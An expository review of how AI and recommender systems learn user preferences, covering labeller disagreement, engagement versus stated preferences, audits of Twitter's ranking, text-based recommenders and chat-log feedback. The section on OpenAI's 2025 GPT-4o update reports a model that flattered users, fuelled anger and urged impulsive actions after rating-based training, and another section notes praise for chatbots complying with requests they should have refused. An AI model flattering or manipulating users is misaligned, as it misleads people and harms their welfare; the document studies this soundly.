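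A personalised reward model would learn from this that Maya dislikes cautions, and would leave them out of her answers even when she needs one. But her labels show how she interpreted the labelling instructions, not which answers she wants for herself. The developer can fix this by telling both labellers which meaning of "helpful" it intends. But if Maya prefers letters in short sentences and Tom prefers long ones, no definition of "helpful" should make them agree, and each can have the letter they like.

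Some research on personalisation blurs this distinction. In Poddar and colleagues' main language test, one simulated user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one, whereas real people generally want both. The test shows that the method can detect which of two criteria produced a set of choices, but labellers working from different instructions would produce the same pattern. For example, a system that treated the two halves of HH-RLHF as two kinds of user would conclude that one kind doesn't mind harmful answers, when those labellers had been asked about something else.

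The conflicts between datasets are ambiguous for the same reason. Reddit users may enjoy jokes more than other people do, or the same person may vote for a joke on Reddit and reject it when an assistant tells it. Comparing datasets can't show which explanation is right, because both the people and the task differ between them.

A developer could test whether labellers disagree about what "helpful" means or about what they want by giving some of them a precise definition and others only the word. If 60% choose A with only the word and 95% choose it with the definition, most of the disagreement was probably about what the word meant. But people given the definition might agree because they set their own preferences aside to follow it, so the developer should also ask labellers which answer they would want for themselves. Repeating some questions would help to rule out disagreement that comes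 from labellers contradicting themselves. Any disagreement that remains about what people want for themselves is a much better basis for personalisation than the original disagreement.

Movva and colleagues personalised only one such preference, between paragraphs and bulleted lists. It varied more from person to person than any other feature they measured, and they estimate that 18% of labellers prefer paragraphs, unlike the majority. Learning this preference from 16 of a person's conversations raised AUROC by only about 1.1%. They accept a smaller gain than a fully personalised model might achieve because adapting format carries little risk, whereas adapting to someone's politics could put them in an echo chamber. Even a sincere difference in values may be unsuitable for personalisation if other people bear the consequences, as they would if a chatbot stopped refusing dangerous requests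 from users who dislike refusals.

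## Evidence from deployed systems: clicks, ratings and written preferences

Most deployed systems learn from users who are busy with something else, rather than from labellers paid to judge answers. A video site records what its users watch, a shop records what they buy, and a chatbot company counts their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those that people report "stated preferences". A large platform can collect revealed preferences from millions of people at almost no cost, which makes it easy to trust them too much.

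### Why people keep scrolling after they have had enough

Engagement (clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour) can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be a safer choice.

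Their model divides each user in two. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, an item tempts it and the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average:

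items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the time when system 2 wants to be on the platform. The terms with p cover the items that the user views after system 2 has lost interest. Each of these items lowers the net benefit by W and adds nothing to it. System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects a negative net benefit. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

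| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform can lengthen the average visit from 5 items to 9 either by holding the user's interest better or by tempting them more. The first raises the user's net benefit to 9 and the second cuts it to 1, but a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell which has happened. If it makes the feed even more tempting, the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

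The decision to visit is better evidence in this model, because system 2 makes it. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, and they would visit either of the feeds that keep them for 9 items. People also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out. Temptation is not always harmful. In another of the paper's examples, items become more valuable as they become more tempting, and engagement and benefit rise together until the temptation gets too strong.

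The model treats system 2's wishes as the person's real ones, but someone who spends an hour laughing at silly videos may not be making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

### Clicks depend on what the system shows

A user can't click on something that never appears. Suppose a news feed shows someone nine stories about politics and one about science, and they read three of the political stories and the science story. Their clicks suggest that they like politics three times as much as science, but they read only a third of the political stories and the only science story. A platform can correct for this if it records what it showed and where on the page, but it still learns nothing about subjects it never showed.

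*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the clicks of 698 users of a news recommender with profiles in which they had weighted their own interests. Similarity averaged 0.45 for news categories and 0.08 for publishers, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical proportions). On average, a user's three most-clicked categories held only 26% of the weight in their profile.

According to the audit's interpretation, the profiles are informative but incomplete, though this conclusion depends on the measure. Profiles and clicks would seem to broadly agree if only the top category were checked, but a comparison of the full lists would suggest that profiles explain little. The gap could come from an out-of-date profile, an unusual week of news, the recommender's choice of stories or impulsive clicking, and averages like these can't separate those causes.

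Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants thought they were prioritising quality while the algorithm optimised for engagement. When they put together a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources than those in an engagement-maximising feed and were more satisfied with the result. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what the person would find entertaining and relevant.

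Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no gap, so the interviews can't show how common gaps are. They had participants choose for an invented person to reduce the pressure to look good. But choosing for somebody else also removes the temptation that may have caused the gap, so it isn't clear that the participants would have enjoyed living with such a feed themselves.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

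The best direct comparison of engagement with stated preferences comes from an audit of Twitter (now X), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, later published in *PNAS Nexus*). Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

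The newest-first timeline controls for whom people follow. Without it, an angry timeline might only mean that someone follows angry accounts. People might also prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow, in which case the algorithm is giving them what they want. The question about each tweet addresses this possibility.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
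| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

In the audit, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first selection. The algorithm also amplified anger most in political tweets, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the engagement-based timeline made people spend longer on the platform, so the timeline that increased use also selected political content that people said they wanted less.

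In an exploratory analysis that they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each person from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness.

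Most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A left-leaning reader, for example, would see fewer conservatives insulting liberals but about as many liberals insulting conservatives. The effect on readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of the engagement timeline.

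The researchers reduced this drawback by breaking ties, which were common, in favour of tweets without hostility. The resulting timeline had much less hostility towards the other side and no more content from the reader's own side than the existing timelines. This rule overrides none of the users' stated preferences, but it adds a goal that came from the researchers rather than from those preferences.

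The third timeline also drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could search a much larger pool and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The new timeline was bound to do well on stated preference, because the audit used the same answers to select its tweets and to measure whether people wanted them. Nobody actually used this timeline, so the audit can't show whether people would have been happier with it a month later.

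Milli and colleagues regard the survey answers as more reflective than clicks, but respondents may have tired while answering a long list of questions about 20 tweets, and some may have formed a preference only when asked. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

### Written preferences and the problem of scoring them

Platforms can't ask users about every post. They collect survey answers and offer controls such as a "not interested" button, but *CTRL-Rec* (2025) notes that these signals are sparse. A written preference covers far more items. For example, a request for more history, but nothing else about war, applies to thousands of books the user has never seen.

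The usual alternative is collaborative filtering, which finds people with similar histories and recommends what they chose. It has little data to work with when a user is new, a problem known as cold start. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) found that language models working from written preferences could compete with collaborative filtering in that situation.

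In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (2026), Cruz and co-authors used six datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. A language model that had read a user's past reviews predicted preferences as well as collaborative filtering trained on roughly a million interactions, and combining the two worked best. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) reports the same pattern. Text did much better than collaborative filtering for new users and remained competitive as their histories grew. A language model could also reduce the text to a compact table of readable features that kept most of the text's predictive value.

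The language model also uses what it learned in training, which probably includes discussion of many of the same books and products, whereas collaborative filtering only has data on who chose each item. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a few reviews contain as much information about a person as a million clicks. Reviews do have an advantage over clicks, because people write them after using the product and often give reasons. But only some buyers write reviews, so the results may not apply to the rest.

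Studies of recommender systems usually hide an item that the person went on to choose and check how high the system ranks it. A common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, which for one hidden item equals 1/log₂(1 + rank). This gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh, so a change in rank affects the score more near the top of the list than further down.

This score treats whatever the person chose next as the right item, so it has the same weakness as the interview tests that treated people's later answers as the truth. If someone asks for more history but buys another thriller, a system that ranked the thriller first scores 1, while one that put two history books above it scores 0.5. Training on this score would teach a system to disregard such requests whenever people don't act on them. The results on text therefore show that written preferences improve predictions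 of choices, which is useful when people choose well, but they don't show that the recommendations serve people better.

*Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a production system for music, podcasts and audiobooks in which a language model writes a profile of each user from their listening. Users can add a note, such as "more jazz", which the system stores separately so that the language model can distinguish what the user asked for from what their behaviour suggests. *CTRL-Rec* ranks items using both engagement and requests in ordinary language. Both designs still require someone to decide how much a request should count when the user's behaviour contradicts it.

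### Thumbs-up ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

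OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had already been training ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

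A simple calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still favours the honest answer by the same amount.

OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

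The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with the rest, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

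An A/B test can show an update's effects only on the outcomes it measures. This one relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a flattering model would likely pass. Immediate ratings had hidden the same kind of failure in the shopping experiment.

OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Measuring long-term satisfaction should detect flattery that people tire of, but it will be less useful for detecting bad advice when users never find out it was bad.

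### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Most users never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but many react in their next message, for instance by thanking the chatbot or asking for a missing label on a chart. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such reactions in two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a service that people used for everyday tasks, free in exchange for sharing their conversations.

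The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, sorting negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in conversations, and nearly all of it was negative. Some of this may not be criticism of the answer, because a person who rephrases a request may have only just worked out what they want.

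Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, they were also of lower quality. The researchers read examples and found users praising a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused, partly to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers that should have been refusals.

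Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve training. They used GPT-4o-mini to find 20,000 conversations with negative feedback and to write better answers, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together. They trained two small open models on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests. In another comparison, they used training that encouraged the answers users had praised and discouraged the ones they had criticised. The table shows the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks.

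| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, more detailed requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst on detailed requests. On WildBench, using the complaint did worse than ignoring it for both models and both collections. Much of the improvement elsewhere came from copying a stronger model, since even answers to random requests helped.

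The training method may explain this pattern. The model is given only the original request but learns to produce an answer that already deals with the complaint, so it has to predict what the person will object to. When a request is short, many people probably want the same missing thing, such as more detail, and the prediction is often right. When the request spells out what the person wants, adding something they didn't ask for can make the answer worse. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model less likely to follow clear instructions closely.

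Noise in the data may also have hidden some of the benefit. In the harder of two tests of the detector, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of the real cases. The benchmarks also used GPT-4, rather than the users who had complained, to judge the answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' reactions carry information that language models miss. If so, an automated judge would also miss part of what a model learned from them. A better test would be to show the improved answers to the people who had complained.

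### Where users were assigned at random

Platforms build each feed from a person's past behaviour. If users with angrier feeds spend longer online, the feed may be keeping them there, or people who spend longer online may like angrier posts. Distinguishing these explanations requires random assignment, as with the studies of advice.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. This makes stated preferences harder to use as a check on the algorithm. If a feed can change political opinions, it may also change which political posts people say they want, and a survey taken after months of use would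 then partly measure the feed's influence.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some of these moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or added news from credible sources.

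Averaged over the five alternatives, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being did not change detectably. Use of X therefore rose without an improvement in reported experience, but these are averages over all participants, so they don't show that the same people spent longer on X and enjoyed it less.

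The five rankings followed researchers' ideas of what is good for society, so the experiment doesn't test whether people are better off when a feed follows their own stated preferences. A laboratory experiment planned in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It will ask people which types of content they want before randomising, and then study the effect on their well-being. Solheim and Wang's earlier field experiment found that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity. Those users may have wanted to get away from weight-loss advice, but a system that groups posts by topic treats the two interests as similar.

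Researchers could test stated preferences in the field by asking people what they want from their feed, then randomly assigning them to a feed that follows those answers, one that follows engagement, or a mixture. They would need an outcome that neither ranking optimises, because time spent would favour the engagement feed and repeating the original questions would favour the feed based on stated preferences. It would be fairer to ask people some weeks later, after they had used both feeds, which one they would keep.

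Even that would miss some effects of changing the ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues changed only what their participants saw on desktop computers, so the people writing the posts still had a strong incentive to write for the platforms' usual algorithms. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, writers would adapt, and users would choose from different posts.
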